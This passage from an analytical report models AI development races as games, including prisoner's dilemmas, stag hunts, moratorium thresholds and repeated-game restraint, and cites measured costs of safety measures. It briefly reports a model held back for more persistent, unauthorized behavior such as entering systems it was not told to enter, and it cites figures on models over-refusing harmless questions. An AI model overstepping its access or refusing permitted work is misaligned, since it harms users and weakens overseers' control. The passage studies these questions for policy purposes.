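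The model's main weakness is that the top score always wins, even by a hair. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Their parameter m, the "decisiveness" of the race, determines how much a lead in performance improves the odds of winning. If two states are equally capable and only one takes full precautions, the careful one wins with probability

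x = 1/(1 + exp(m)).

That is 0.45 when m is 0.2 and 0.1 when m is 2.2. The same precautions can therefore put a state at either end of the running example, depending on how much luck still affects the research.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. Otherwise, the benefit when rivals learn they are far apart in capability outweighs the danger when they learn they are close. They cite Einstein's remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. This matters for agreements because inspections that verify restraint may also reveal who is ahead.

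### Speed against the risk of disaster

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, measure the handicap as a difference in speed. Their race lasts a fixed number of rounds. A developer that follows safety rules moves at speed 1, and one that ignores them moves at speed s, which is above 1. The first to finish takes a large prize, and developers that finish together share it. A developer that ignores safety throughout has a probability p of losing everything. (*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tests a version of this race on people.)

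If the prize is close and dwarfs what developers earn along the way, the average payoffs per round are simple. Counting the whole prize as 1 per round at normal speed, they are:

- R = 1/2
- T = (1 − p)s
- P = (1 − p)s/2
- S = 0

Han and colleagues then simulate a population of 100 developers who tend to copy whoever is doing better. Mutual restraint leaves developers better off than mutual racing if p is above 1 − 1/s. Restraint spreads through the population if it is also risk-dominant, which requires R + S to exceed T + P, that is, p to be above 1 − 1/(3s).

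| Region | Better for developers as a group | What spreads | p when s = 1.5 | p when s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Racing | Racing | Below 0.33 | Below 0.67 |
| Dilemma | Restraint | Racing | 0.33 to 0.78 | 0.67 to 0.89 |
| Compliance | Restraint | Restraint | Above 0.78 | Above 0.89 |

The dilemma region contains both games from the previous section. R is at least as large as T once p reaches 1 − 1/(2s), which is 0.67 when s is 1.5 and 0.83 when s is 3. The developers are in a prisoner's dilemma below that point and a stag hunt above it, but even in the stag hunt, racing remains the safer bet until p reaches the upper threshold. Mutual racing is an equilibrium at any p below 1, because a careful developer earns nothing against a racer.

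These are very high risks for a developer to run before it prefers to keep an agreement. They are so high partly because the model assumes that a careful developer never beats a racer, even one that is only slightly faster, and gets none of the prize if the racer's project ends in disaster.

A larger speed advantage makes the dilemma region narrower. Its width is 2/(3s), so it shrinks from 0.44 to 0.22 as s rises from 1.5 to 3. This doesn't help safety, because the innovation region takes its place. Two racers reach the prize sooner than two careful developers, so the faster racing is, the more risk the developers will accept for it. In RAND's model, mutual racing has no such benefit and only adds danger. The innovation region is also defined only by the developers' welfare, so the public might well want restraint there.

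Speed matters much less when the prize is far off. In simulations with a million rounds instead of 100, developers care more about what they earn each round, and the chance of being caught matters more than speed. A given safety handicap therefore threatens an agreement most when the parties think the finish is near.

Other versions of the model change the size of the dilemma region. The region grows with the number of developers, because a single racer is enough to take the prize. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) finds less unsafe development when a few developers have far more connections than the rest. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), careful developers can slow a racer down, but doing so slows them too. If the sanction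 can stop both the racer and the developer imposing it, restraint becomes risk-dominant throughout the dilemma region.

### What safety measures cost today

Nobody has measured x or s for a real AI agreement. Researchers and companies have measured the drawbacks of some individual safeguards, and many of those drawbacks are small.

Better engineering can nearly eliminate a substantial safety handicap. One example is a filter that checks conversations with Anthropic's models for dangerous content, such as help with chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless questions by 0.38%. The next version adds about 1% to computing costs and refuses 0.05% of harmless questions. It screens every exchange with a check that uses little compute and passes only suspicious exchanges to one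 that uses more.

Safety training can also make a model less capable, an effect researchers call the safety tax. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines it as the drop in reasoning performance after safety training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment on a reasoning model in which better safety came with larger losses of general ability. But *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities from adding synthetic text to the data a model first learns from. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming an unavoidable loss.

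Part of the safety handicap is lost usefulness. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), models refused 23.9% of culturally sensitive questions and 12.4% of harmless ones. The gap depended on how developers trained the models, and model size didn't predict it.

The tax could still grow as models get larger. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) estimates how fast the effort needed to reach a fixed safety target rises with model size. For small text classifiers, the computing power needed to resist attacks rose with model size to the power 0.60, so a model ten times as large needed about four times as much, a shrinking share of the total. For sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the estimated exponent was 0.89, but the estimate was too uncertain to show whether the share was shrinking. Canale makes no claim about frontier models.

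These measurements probably understate the handicap that a serious agreement would impose. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes developers as willing to give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. If so, they will mostly adopt safeguards that sacrifice little usefulness. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, likewise estimates that spending on safety staff is negligible compared with spending on capability. The evidence shows that developers can bear the handicap from present safeguards, but a compute cap or a pause would impose a far larger one.

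The cost of a delay is harder to estimate. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted by Willison (2026), says that developers recover much of a model's enormous training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that window is four months long, a six-week delay by one company uses up more than a third of it.

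Delays caused by regulation have been fairly rare. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 releases by four companies between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK, compared with the United States. Data protection law seems to have been the main reason, and GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused any delays. But a late release in Europe costs a company sales there without necessarily slowing its research, so these figures are little help in predicting who would win a race.

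### Delays that grow

A fixed safety handicap, such as needing 1% more computing power to run a filter, stays the same size however the race goes, but a compounding one grows because a developer with weaker models gets less help from them with its next round of research.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a takeoff that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The scenario assumes that a lab at full speed puts 50% of its computing power into capability research and 5% into safety research, and that the takeoff then lasts 18 months. By the end, research moves ten times as fast as it would have at the start with the same computing power. The first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half only 3.

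Gan's equations make it possible to compare a restrained lab with a racing one at the moment the racer finishes.

| How the restrained lab differs from the racer | How late it finishes | How far it has come when the racer finishes |
|---|---|---|
| It spends 5% of its computing power on safety research, and the racer adds that 5% to capability research | 0.5 months | 85% |
| It follows the same path two months behind | 2 months | 60% |
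| It puts 25% of its computing power into capability research instead of 50% | 4.1 months | 44% |

A delay of a few months can mean a large gap in capability. Halving the research share delays the finish by only about four months, because the lab's stock of chips keeps growing. A lab two months behind trails the racer by about 8 capability points out of 100 after a year, and by 40 points when the racer finishes.

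So the 60-day testing period from the beginning of this report could be a minor handicap today and a decisive one during a takeoff. The prize determines whether the delay in months or the gap in capability matters more. If a company loses only two months of sales, the delay is a fair guide. If a government could use a temporary lead to disarm its rivals, the gap in capability matters more, and x could be close to zero after a short delay.

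The size of this effect depends heavily on the assumed acceleration. If AI helped less with research, or if chips or experiments became bottlenecks, the gap would grow more slowly. Gan's equations also describe a single lab, so they leave out the possibility that a restrained lab might catch up by copying or stealing what the racer had learned.

### When safety pays for itself

The analysis so far has treated safety only as a handicap, but customers may pay more for a model they can trust. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks and the company wanted to balance that against unauthorized behavior. Few businesses want an agent that breaks into systems it wasn't told to enter, so fixing such a fault makes the product better as well as safer. Canale also cites earlier work in which training on human feedback made small models less capable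 but improved the test results of larger ones.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that as AI makes work cheap to produce, checking that the work is right will be the scarce skill. Companies that can verify and guarantee what their systems do would then have an advantage. However, the paper also predicts that many companies will deploy unverified systems, because they keep the profit while others bear much of the risk.

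RAND's payoffs show how much this could help. Let v be the value that safety adds for a party that keeps to the restriction, whatever its rival does, so that R and S both rise by v. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium if c + v is at least G, and the required confidence falls from G/c to (G − v)/c. With G = 1.2 and c = 2, a v of 0.4 lowers the required confidence from 60% to 40%, which makes mutual restraint risk-dominant. If v were larger than G, restraint would be the best choice even against a racer, so the parties would not need an agreement.

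This idea gained some support in November 2026, when Anthropic's shares jumped after it announced a delay for safety (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). But the essay announcing the delay also called for mandatory testing and limits on other developers (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Investors may have been pricing in a law that would slow Anthropic's rivals too, and one day's share price isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

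How much customers value safety also depends on the restriction. Customers notice reliability and security, so testing for those may pay for itself. They gain much less from a cap on training compute, because it mostly protects other people and gives customers a weaker product.

Better safety research could shrink the handicap without any help from customers, by letting a developer move faster at the same level of risk. But Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as the fastest possible AI development, so that keeping the two in step would barely slow development.

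## Does the danger of unrestricted AI deter the defector itself?

Safety restrictions handicap the parties that keep to them, which tempts each party to defect. The danger of unrestricted AI could cancel that temptation, even without inspectors or penalties. But a party deciding whether to race has reason to weigh only the danger its own racing would add, since the rest would exist anyway.

Suppose the risk of disaster is zero if both sides hold back, 20% if one races and 21% if both do. Each side loses 100 if there is a disaster, and a side that races gains 5 whatever its rival does. The first side to race adds 20 percentage points of risk, an expected loss of 20, so neither wants to go first. But once one side is racing, the other adds only one point by joining in, so it joins, gaining 5 for an expected loss of 1. Making the disaster four times as bad wouldn't stop it, because the expected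 loss would rise only to 4.

If the second racer added no danger, as in RAND's model, mutual racing would be an equilibrium no matter how bad the disaster was. Danger can therefore keep rivals in an agreement without being enough to end a race that has already begun.

### Private and shared disasters

Whether the danger deters a defector also depends on who suffers the disaster. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, the danger is private, and only a player who wins or ties for first can suffer a disaster. A rival's recklessness doesn't make that disaster more likely, so a player who still expects to win or tie has as much reason to be careful as before.

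*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) examines a disaster that harms both sides equally, whoever causes it. Two countries are close to deploying AGI, and the first to deploy gets all the benefit. Let V be the value of AGI that works as intended, I the cost of deploying it and D the loss each country suffers in a disaster. If AGI has an 80% chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster, the country that deploys can expect 0.8V − 0.2D − I, and its rival can expect −0.2D.

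A country that is sure its rival is about to deploy will want to deploy first whenever 0.8V is greater than I. The size of the disaster, D, doesn't affect this choice because the term 0.2D appears in both payoffs. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. If I is 1, the country deploys once V passes 1.25, but deploying has a positive expected payoff only if V is above 3.75 when D is 10, or above 26.25 when D is 100. Tan calls the range between 1.25 and the break-even value of V the "suicide region", because countries there deploy even though they expect to lose by it. The region grows as D increases.

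Tan concludes that greater danger doesn't deter countries from racing and that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work. The first conclusion depends on the rival deploying anyway, which the model assumes because it describes a race already under way. If both countries could instead wait, the same payoffs would produce four different games, assuming that waiting together is worth 0 to each and that each has an even chance of being first if both try to deploy.

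| Game | Value of working AGI if D = 10 | Value of working AGI if D = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint dominant | Below 1.25 | Below 1.25 |
| Stag hunt | 1.25 to 3.75 | 1.25 to 26.25 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3.75 to 6.25 | 26.25 to 51.25 |
| Deadlock | Above 6.25 | Above 51.25 |

The suicide region is where the game is a stag hunt. A country there does worse by deploying alone than by waiting with its rival, so a pause could hold if each side trusted the other to wait. When V is 5, raising D from 10 to 100 turns the game from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Greater danger therefore helps, but only while each side believes the other might wait.

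Tan proposes turning part of the shared danger into a penalty that only the defector pays. A country or company would have to put up money before deploying AGI and would forfeit it if it deployed without independent safety certification. Its rival would lose nothing, so this cost wouldn't cancel out. The liability would have to be 2D to remove the incentive to deploy too early, and Tan admits nobody could pay that if D were the loss from global ruin.

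### When a moratorium is in a state's interest

In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the second racer adds some danger, but much less than the first. Each of two states either pauses or races to build superintelligence. A state's safety level s is the probability that, if it wins, it keeps control of what it has built. This is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W. If the winner loses control, both states get −C. When W is 1, a safe winner takes everything.

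The remaining parameter, σ, determines how much luck matters. The paper describes σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in its equations one of the states always wins. If the states are equally capable and make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one races, it wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.15/σ)), which is 82% when σ is 0.1.

With one racer, the risk of disaster is 82% of 15%, or 12.3%. With two racers it is 15%. The first racer therefore adds 12.3 points and the second only 2.7. With W = 1, the payoffs are:

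- R = 0.5
- T = 0.695 − 0.1226C
- P = 0.425 − 0.15C
- S = 0.182 − 0.1226C

If a state breaks a mutual pause, its chance of a safe win rises by 0.195, from 0.5 to 0.695, but it also takes on an added expected loss of 0.1226C. It therefore does better to keep pausing once C exceeds 0.195/0.1226, or about 1.6. If its rival is already racing, joining in raises its chance of a safe win by 0.243 and adds an expected loss of only 0.0274C, so pausing is better only once C exceeds about 8.9.

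The general thresholds use B = (1 − s)/σ, a measure of how much racing improves the odds, and k, a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. Pausing is the best reply to a pause if

C > [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − exp(−B)) × k − 1,

and the best reply to racing if

C > [sW/(1 − s)] × (exp(B) − 1) × k − 1.

More luck lowers both thresholds, as the table shows for equally capable states with W = 1.

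| σ | Lone racer's chance of winning | Risk added by first racer | Risk added by second racer | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82% | 12.3 points | 2.7 points | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.2 | 68% | 10.2 points | 4.8 points | 0.8 | 2.2 |

When luck matters more, racing raises a state's chance of winning by less. The second racer also adds more danger, because a paused state would have had a better chance of beating the first racer and preventing a disaster. A smaller prize for winning helps deter racing too. If the prize W falls from 1 to 0.7 while σ stays at 0.1, the thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9.

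Roussel and colleagues divide the possible results into four "worlds". Three of them occur when the states are equally capable. With σ = 0.1 and W = 1, both states race if C is below 1.6 (Preemption) and both pause if C is above 8.9 (Safe Harmony). If C is between those values, the game is a stag hunt (Trust).

The fourth world, Subversion, requires one state to be ahead. Suppose its lead is 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 boost from racing. The leader wins 88% of the time if both pause and 62% of the time if only the laggard races. Racing too would raise the risk of disaster from 5.7% to 15%, so the leader prefers to pause once C passes 1.4. The laggard wins only 12% of the time if both pause but 38% of the time if it races alone, so it keeps racing until C passes 3.6. If C is 3, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

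### What the moratorium model leaves out

A "moratorium" in this model is closer to slow, careful development than to the ban that the Future of Life Institute called for. If both states pause, one of them still wins the race safely, and a state that pauses alone still has an 18% chance of beating a rival that races.

Suppose that a pausing state builds nothing. A lone racer then always wins, so the risk is 15% whether one state races or both do. With W = 1, S becomes −0.15C, while P is still 0.425 − 0.15C. Racing is therefore the best reply to racing at any value of C, and Safe Harmony disappears. A mutual ban can still be an equilibrium if C is large enough, but even then it depends on trust, because each state would race if it expected the other to. The threshold for C depends on how much the states value a world without superintelligence. If each values it at 0.5, halfway between winning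 and losing, C has to be above 2.3. The threshold is 1 if they value it at 0.7, and 3.7 if they value it at 0.3.

The 15% figure is also shaky. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers, including one with more than 2,700 respondents in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on this scale. These surveys were about advanced AI in general, so they don't show how much safer pausing would be than racing. If a paused winner still had a 5% chance of losing control, the two thresholds would rise from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 2.7 and 13.8.

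Because s determines both how dangerous racing is and how fast, raising it can make a race harder to start but also harder to leave. If racing carries a 30% risk, and so twice the boost, pausing is the best reply to a pause once C passes 0.6, but the best reply to racing only once C passes 21. The second threshold is high because a lone racer is now so likely to win that a second racer adds hardly any danger.

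The model may understate the risk that a second racer adds, because in it the race ends as soon as one state wins. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the loser might go on to build its own system. If it did, and each system carried an independent 15% risk, the combined risk would be about 28%, so the second racer would add about 13 percentage points instead of 2.7. It is hard to say whether the loser would carry on, since a winner with a decisive advantage could presumably stop it.

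### How much danger makes firms slow down

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms can change their development speed over time, as real developers can. Their top speed is 1. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and preparedness, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Disaster can occur only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. The hazard, or chance of disaster per unit of time, can grow with that firm's distance above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

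A firm that develops at full speed increases its own profit at rate α and reduces its rival's at a smaller rate, β. The firms discount future profits at rate r.

Since the hazard may grow during a race, Fudenberg and Koh convert it into an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing forever equally valuable. Let Y be the value of both firms racing forever from the safety threshold, divided by a firm's initial profit rate. The effective hazard is

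λ = 1/Y − (r − α + β).

If the hazard above the threshold is constant, λ is that hazard. The table shows which equilibria exist at each level, with an example where α is 0.5 a year, β is 0.3 and g is 0.6.

| Effective hazard λ | Racing an equilibrium? | Pacing an equilibrium? | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Yes | No | Below 8% a year |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Yes | Yes | 8% to 20% a year |
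| Above (1 − g)α | No | Yes | Above 20% a year |

These are Markov perfect equilibria, meaning that each firm's choice depends only on the two capabilities and the safety threshold, and is a best reply in every possible situation, including those that never arise. "Pacing" means that when both firms are at the safety threshold, they advance together at speed g.

The cutoffs come from the profit growth a firm gives up by slowing from full speed to g. A firm that slows alone loses (1 − g)α because its own development contributes less, and this is the upper cutoff. If its rival slows too, the firm regains (1 − g)β because the rival takes less business from it. The net loss from slowing together is therefore (1 − g)(α − β), which is the lower cutoff. Between the cutoffs, both firms would prefer to slow down together, but neither can bring that about just by slowing down itself. This range is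 wider the more the firms hurt each other's profits.

In the example, a 7% annual risk of losing everything isn't enough to support lasting restraint. The firms would accept even more danger if their profits grew faster with capability. Faster safety research lowers the cutoffs, to 2% and 5% if g is 0.9. It can also lower the effective hazard, because racing firms don't get as far ahead of the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh show that it still favors pacing overall.

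The firms in this model care only about profit and see each other's progress immediately. Firms that also cared about harm to society would pace at lower levels of risk, while hidden capabilities would make pacing harder to sustain.

### Why a leader may pause while a follower races

Only the more capable firm's position affects the danger in this model. A follower adds no risk by catching up, so it races until it matches the leader. The leader can reduce the risk by slowing down, but doing so gives up some of its lead. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the follower will do after it catches up.

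Fudenberg and Koh give an example with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5 and an effective hazard of 0.9, at which racing and pacing are both equilibria. The leader starts on the safety threshold, slightly ahead of its rival. If the rival will keep racing after catching up, the leader earns 0.340 per unit of its initial profit rate by pacing until then and 0.345 by racing straight away, so it races. If both firms will pace once they are level, the leader is willing to let its rival catch up.

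A leader far above the safety threshold won't pause, because the systems it has already built stay dangerous while it waits for safety research to catch up, and a long wait would mean losing a lot of growth. Tied firms also race if they are too far above the threshold. An agreement reached late, when capability is far ahead of safety, may therefore fail even though the danger is greater by then.

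Two tied firms can escape a race even though the danger stays the same if only one slows down, because the other then becomes the leader, with a leader's reasons to be careful. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study this effect in *Racing to Ruin*, using a model where any stop is permanent and the danger comes from developing new technology, not from having it. At some point, the hazard reaches the rate at which a firm could increase its profits by continuing while its rival stands still. If one firm stops there, its rival is left alone at the frontier and prefers to stop as well. So if each firm can see immediately when the other stops, and knows the other is rational, neither goes past that point.

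This result is more hopeful than Tan's because a firm that stops can change what its rival does, but it depends on both firms judging the danger in the same way. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that learn of a rival's stop only after a delay and suspect that the rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when rational firms would both like to stop at once.

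### The least worried party

Parties respond to the danger they perceive, and their perceptions can differ widely. The next table uses the Roussel model with equally capable states, W = 1, and a lone racer that wins 82% of the time. Only the perceived risk of losing control varies.

| Perceived risk if a racer wins | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
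| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 5% | 6.8 | 32 |
| 1% | 38 | 171 |

A government that puts the risk of disaster at 1% might still keep to an agreement if it thinks disaster would mean extinction, but one that sees no risk will race however severe a disaster would be.

*The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, argues that the perceived harm from losing control of AI has risen since 2023. Its evidence includes expert statements, new government safety institutes and a poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI poses risks to humanity. But it concludes from current investment and rhetoric that the major powers still think the benefits of racing outweigh the downsides. That conclusion seems right, and public concern is only indirect evidence of what governments believe.

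When any one party can start a race, the party that sees the least danger matters most. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which each member can take some action alone, such as publishing dangerous research. All of them want what is best for everyone, but each estimates the action's value with some random error. The action goes ahead if any member thinks it worthwhile, so the outcome depends on the highest estimate, not the average. If the action is harmful, with a true value one standard deviation below zero, a single person mistakenly takes it 16% of the time, and the chance that at least one of four people does is about 50%.

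The same arithmetic applies to RAND's model. Suppose G is 1.2 and c is really 2, but each party's estimate of c has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.8. Each party then has a 16% chance of estimating c to be below 1.2 and wanting to break an agreement that its rivals are keeping. The chance that at least one party wants to break it is 29% with two parties and 58% with five.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a LessWrong post, points out that sensible people would allow for this problem. Suppose 15 scientists must each decide whether to write a paper that is equally likely to be helpful or harmful, and each one's impression of it is right 75% of the time. If they all follow their own impressions, a harmful paper is 99% likely to appear. But a scientist's choice matters only if all the others stay silent, and their silence suggests that they think the paper is harmful.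 In equilibrium, a scientist with a favorable impression therefore writes the paper only about 15% of the time. That lowers the chance of a harmful paper appearing to about 43%, though a majority vote would lower it to 2%.

This correction would probably be weaker in an AI race. The scientists in the example all want the same result, whereas a developer can profit from racing at others' expense. Each scientist is also free to write, so silence is evidence of what that scientist believes. A developer may be holding back only because it signed an agreement, so its restraint is weaker evidence that it thinks racing is dangerous.

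Fear of AI can also lead a party to race if it trusts itself more than its rival. In Tan's model, suppose the loss from disaster, D, is 100, and a country gives its own AGI an 85% chance of working and its rival's 75%. If the country is sure that its rival will otherwise deploy, going first reduces its expected loss from disaster by 10. That exceeds the deployment cost of 1, so it would deploy first even if AGI had no economic value. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and argues that Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman have all used this reasoning to justify competing. The premium grows with D, so the parties most afraid of AI may also be the most eager to deploy first.

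### How far developers and governments disagree

The leaders of several top labs have said they would slow down if others did. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. According to Fudenberg and Koh, he answered "I think so", and Amodei agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that in September Altman said pacing would be worth its significant costs, and Musk endorsed Amodei's proposals with the words "Dario is right". If the executives mean what they say, they have the preferences of players in a stag hunt.

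Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects a coordinated slowdown. He has said publicly that every lab already has the incentive to train its models safely and faces "significant liability" if they cause harm. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, likewise thinks market forces are enough. Both treat the danger as falling mostly on the company that causes it. If they are right, a careful company should slow down by itself when it needs to, and an agreement would add little. Their argument is reasonable for faults that drive away customers or lead to lawsuits, but much weaker for a disaster that would also ruin the company's competitors and the courts.

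Huang also disagrees about the size of the danger. He said there is "a 0% chance" that the world will end by 2030 (Hong 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). That is a narrow claim, and Huang calls concerns about AI safety legitimate, but 0% is far below the 15% in the Roussel model. He suspects that the executives who warn of catastrophe have ulterior motives, and his own company profits from faster AI development, so neither side's public statements are a reliable guide to its private beliefs.

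The governments that would have to restrain these companies sounded less worried than most of the lab leaders. Martindale (2026), in *AI leaders clash over safety fears*, reports that Chinese authorities and President Trump dismissed the executives' warnings as fearmongering. Hong reports that Trump also rejected calls for more AI regulation and posted that "Whoever wins AI, WINS" and that he would not stifle its growth. His post was mainly about the prize for winning. A government can take the danger seriously and still race if it thinks the prize is large enough or expects its rival to race anyway.

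## Can future dealings sustain restraint if the race may end for good?

A party that would gain by cheating once may still refrain if it has to deal with the same rivals again. Most of the models so far leave this out because each side chooses only once. Real developers choose again with every new AI system, so each can make its future restraint depend on what its rivals do now.

### How repetition supports restraint

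Suppose companies A and B decide every three months whether to keep to a restriction. Each time, both get 3 (R) if they both hold back and 1 (P) if they both race. If only one races, it gets 5 (T) and the other gets 0 (S). This is a prisoner's dilemma, so if they chose only once, both would race. But A can announce that it will hold back until B races, and then race in every period after that. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger.

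Whether the threat deters B depends on B's discount factor, δ, the value B places today on a payoff of 1 in the next period. The economist Rasmusen notes that people discount future payoffs both because they prefer to be paid sooner and because the game may not continue. If B values next period's profit at 80% of today's and thinks there is a 60% chance that the race will continue, its δ is 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48.

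If B always holds back, it gets R in every period, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. If it races, it gets T once and P in every later period, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good as racing if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With these payoffs the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5, so a company with a δ of 0.48 would cheat. If δ is 0.8, restraint is worth 15 and cheating only 9. With a larger safety handicap, companies must be more patient to keep to the restrictions. If T were 9, for example, δ would have to be at least 0.75.

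A milder strategy is tit-for-tat, which starts with restraint and then copies what the rival did in the previous period. Against tit-for-tat, B can race once, hold back for one period while A races, and then return to mutual restraint. To make that unprofitable too, δ must be at least (T − R)/(R − S), which is 0.67 here. Tit-for-tat therefore requires more patient rivals than grim trigger does, but a single false alarm doesn't have to end the agreement for good.

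These thresholds assume that A notices the cheating within one period and carries out its threat. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, where firms see each other's progress immediately, grim trigger can sustain permanent pacing if both firms do at least as well under it as under mutual racing and the danger is low enough that they would carry out a threat to race. If either firm would do worse by pacing, no threat can sustain it.

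### What the folk theorem leaves open

Cooperation sustained by grim trigger is an example of the folk theorem. In an endlessly repeated game, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible average payoffs that give each player more than it could get if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the example, a company can guarantee itself 1 per period by always racing, so sufficiently patient companies can sustain an equilibrium in which both get 3.

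Many other equilibria are possible. For example, A could race every other period while B always holds back, which gives A an average of 4 and B an average of 1.5. B might accept this because objecting would lead to mutual racing, which gives B only 1. Racing in every period also remains an equilibrium, since a company that expects its rival to race whatever happens gains nothing by holding back. Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, describe the set of possible outcomes as "essentially unrestricted". So the theorem shows that patient rivals can keep to an agreement, but it gives no reason to expect that they will.

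Cooperation between developers could make the public less safe. In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, two firms can both earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. Repeated play can also strengthen states' incentives to compete, as it did when Root added it to his model of the United States and China.

### When both sides can see the end coming

Suppose both companies know that the race will end after ten periods. In the tenth, neither has any future dealings to protect, so both race. Since both will race in the tenth period whatever happens, neither can deter cheating in the ninth by threatening to do so, and they race then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Friedman and Oprea (2012) write in *A Continuous Dilemma* that John Nash was apparently the first to point out, in private letters, that cooperation unravels in this way and that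 patient players can cooperate if the game has no end.

Very fast responses can prevent this unraveling. *Time Flies* (Cheikbossian, Meloso and Sekeris) summarizes the argument that a player who can punish a cheater instantly always has some time left to do so, however close the end is. But fast punishment helps little if a single move can win the game.

Unraveling also depends on what kind of game the parties play at the end. Benoît and Krishna show that cooperation can survive a known end date if the endgame has several equilibria and some are bad enough to serve as threats. An AI race could end that way. Suppose the ten periods lead up to one decisive contest with the prizes and handicap of the running example (10 for first, 4 for second and x = 0.3) and a danger, c, of 3. The contest is a stag hunt in which mutual restraint is worth 7 to each company and mutual racing is worth 4. The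 companies can agree to hold back in the contest if nobody has cheated earlier, and to race otherwise. A company that cheats in the tenth period would then gain 2 in that period but lose 3 in the contest. The threat of racing in the final contest can therefore support restraint in the periods before it, when cheating is much less dangerous.

Rivals can sustain restraint even if their final contest is a prisoner's dilemma, provided nobody knows when it will come. A decisive AI breakthrough would be a last round of this kind, because nobody knows its date in advance and the loser could not punish the winner afterwards by withdrawing its own restraint.

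But an uncertain end date may not be enough if both sides know the end is becoming more likely. Benoît and Krishna give an example in which the chance of another round starts near 100% and falls toward 50%, with R = 2, P = 0 and S = −3. If T is 4, the grim-trigger threshold is 50%. The chance never falls that low, so sufficiently patient players can cooperate indefinitely. If T is 5, the threshold is 60%, and both players race from the first round. They do so even if the chance starts at 99.5% and stays above 60% for 160 rounds, because both know that restraint will eventually fail.

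In *Repeated Games with Asymptotically Finite Horizons*, Bernheim and Dasgupta (1995) study games in which the chance of another round approaches zero. They find that cooperation can survive in some of these games, depending on how the chance falls. Cooperation couldn't survive in the two-choice prisoner's dilemma above, because the players would eventually be almost sure that each round was the last.

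### A race that can end in any round

In a report for RAND, Abraham and colleagues argue that ordinary repeated games miss a critical feature of AGI: it is a one-time event, and the game ends once somebody develops it. They therefore combine their one-shot model with a repeated game. In each round, two countries choose between restraint and racing. With probability p, nobody develops AGI in that round and the race continues. Otherwise AGI arrives, and the countries receive the one-shot payoffs for the choices they made in that round.

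While the race continues, the countries also earn interim returns from ordinary AI progress. Each gets C per round if both hold back and D if both race, and a country that races alone gets F. On average the race continues for another p/(1 − p) rounds, so the total values are:

- Permanent mutual restraint: R + [p/(1 − p)]C
- Permanent mutual racing: R − c + [p/(1 − p)]D

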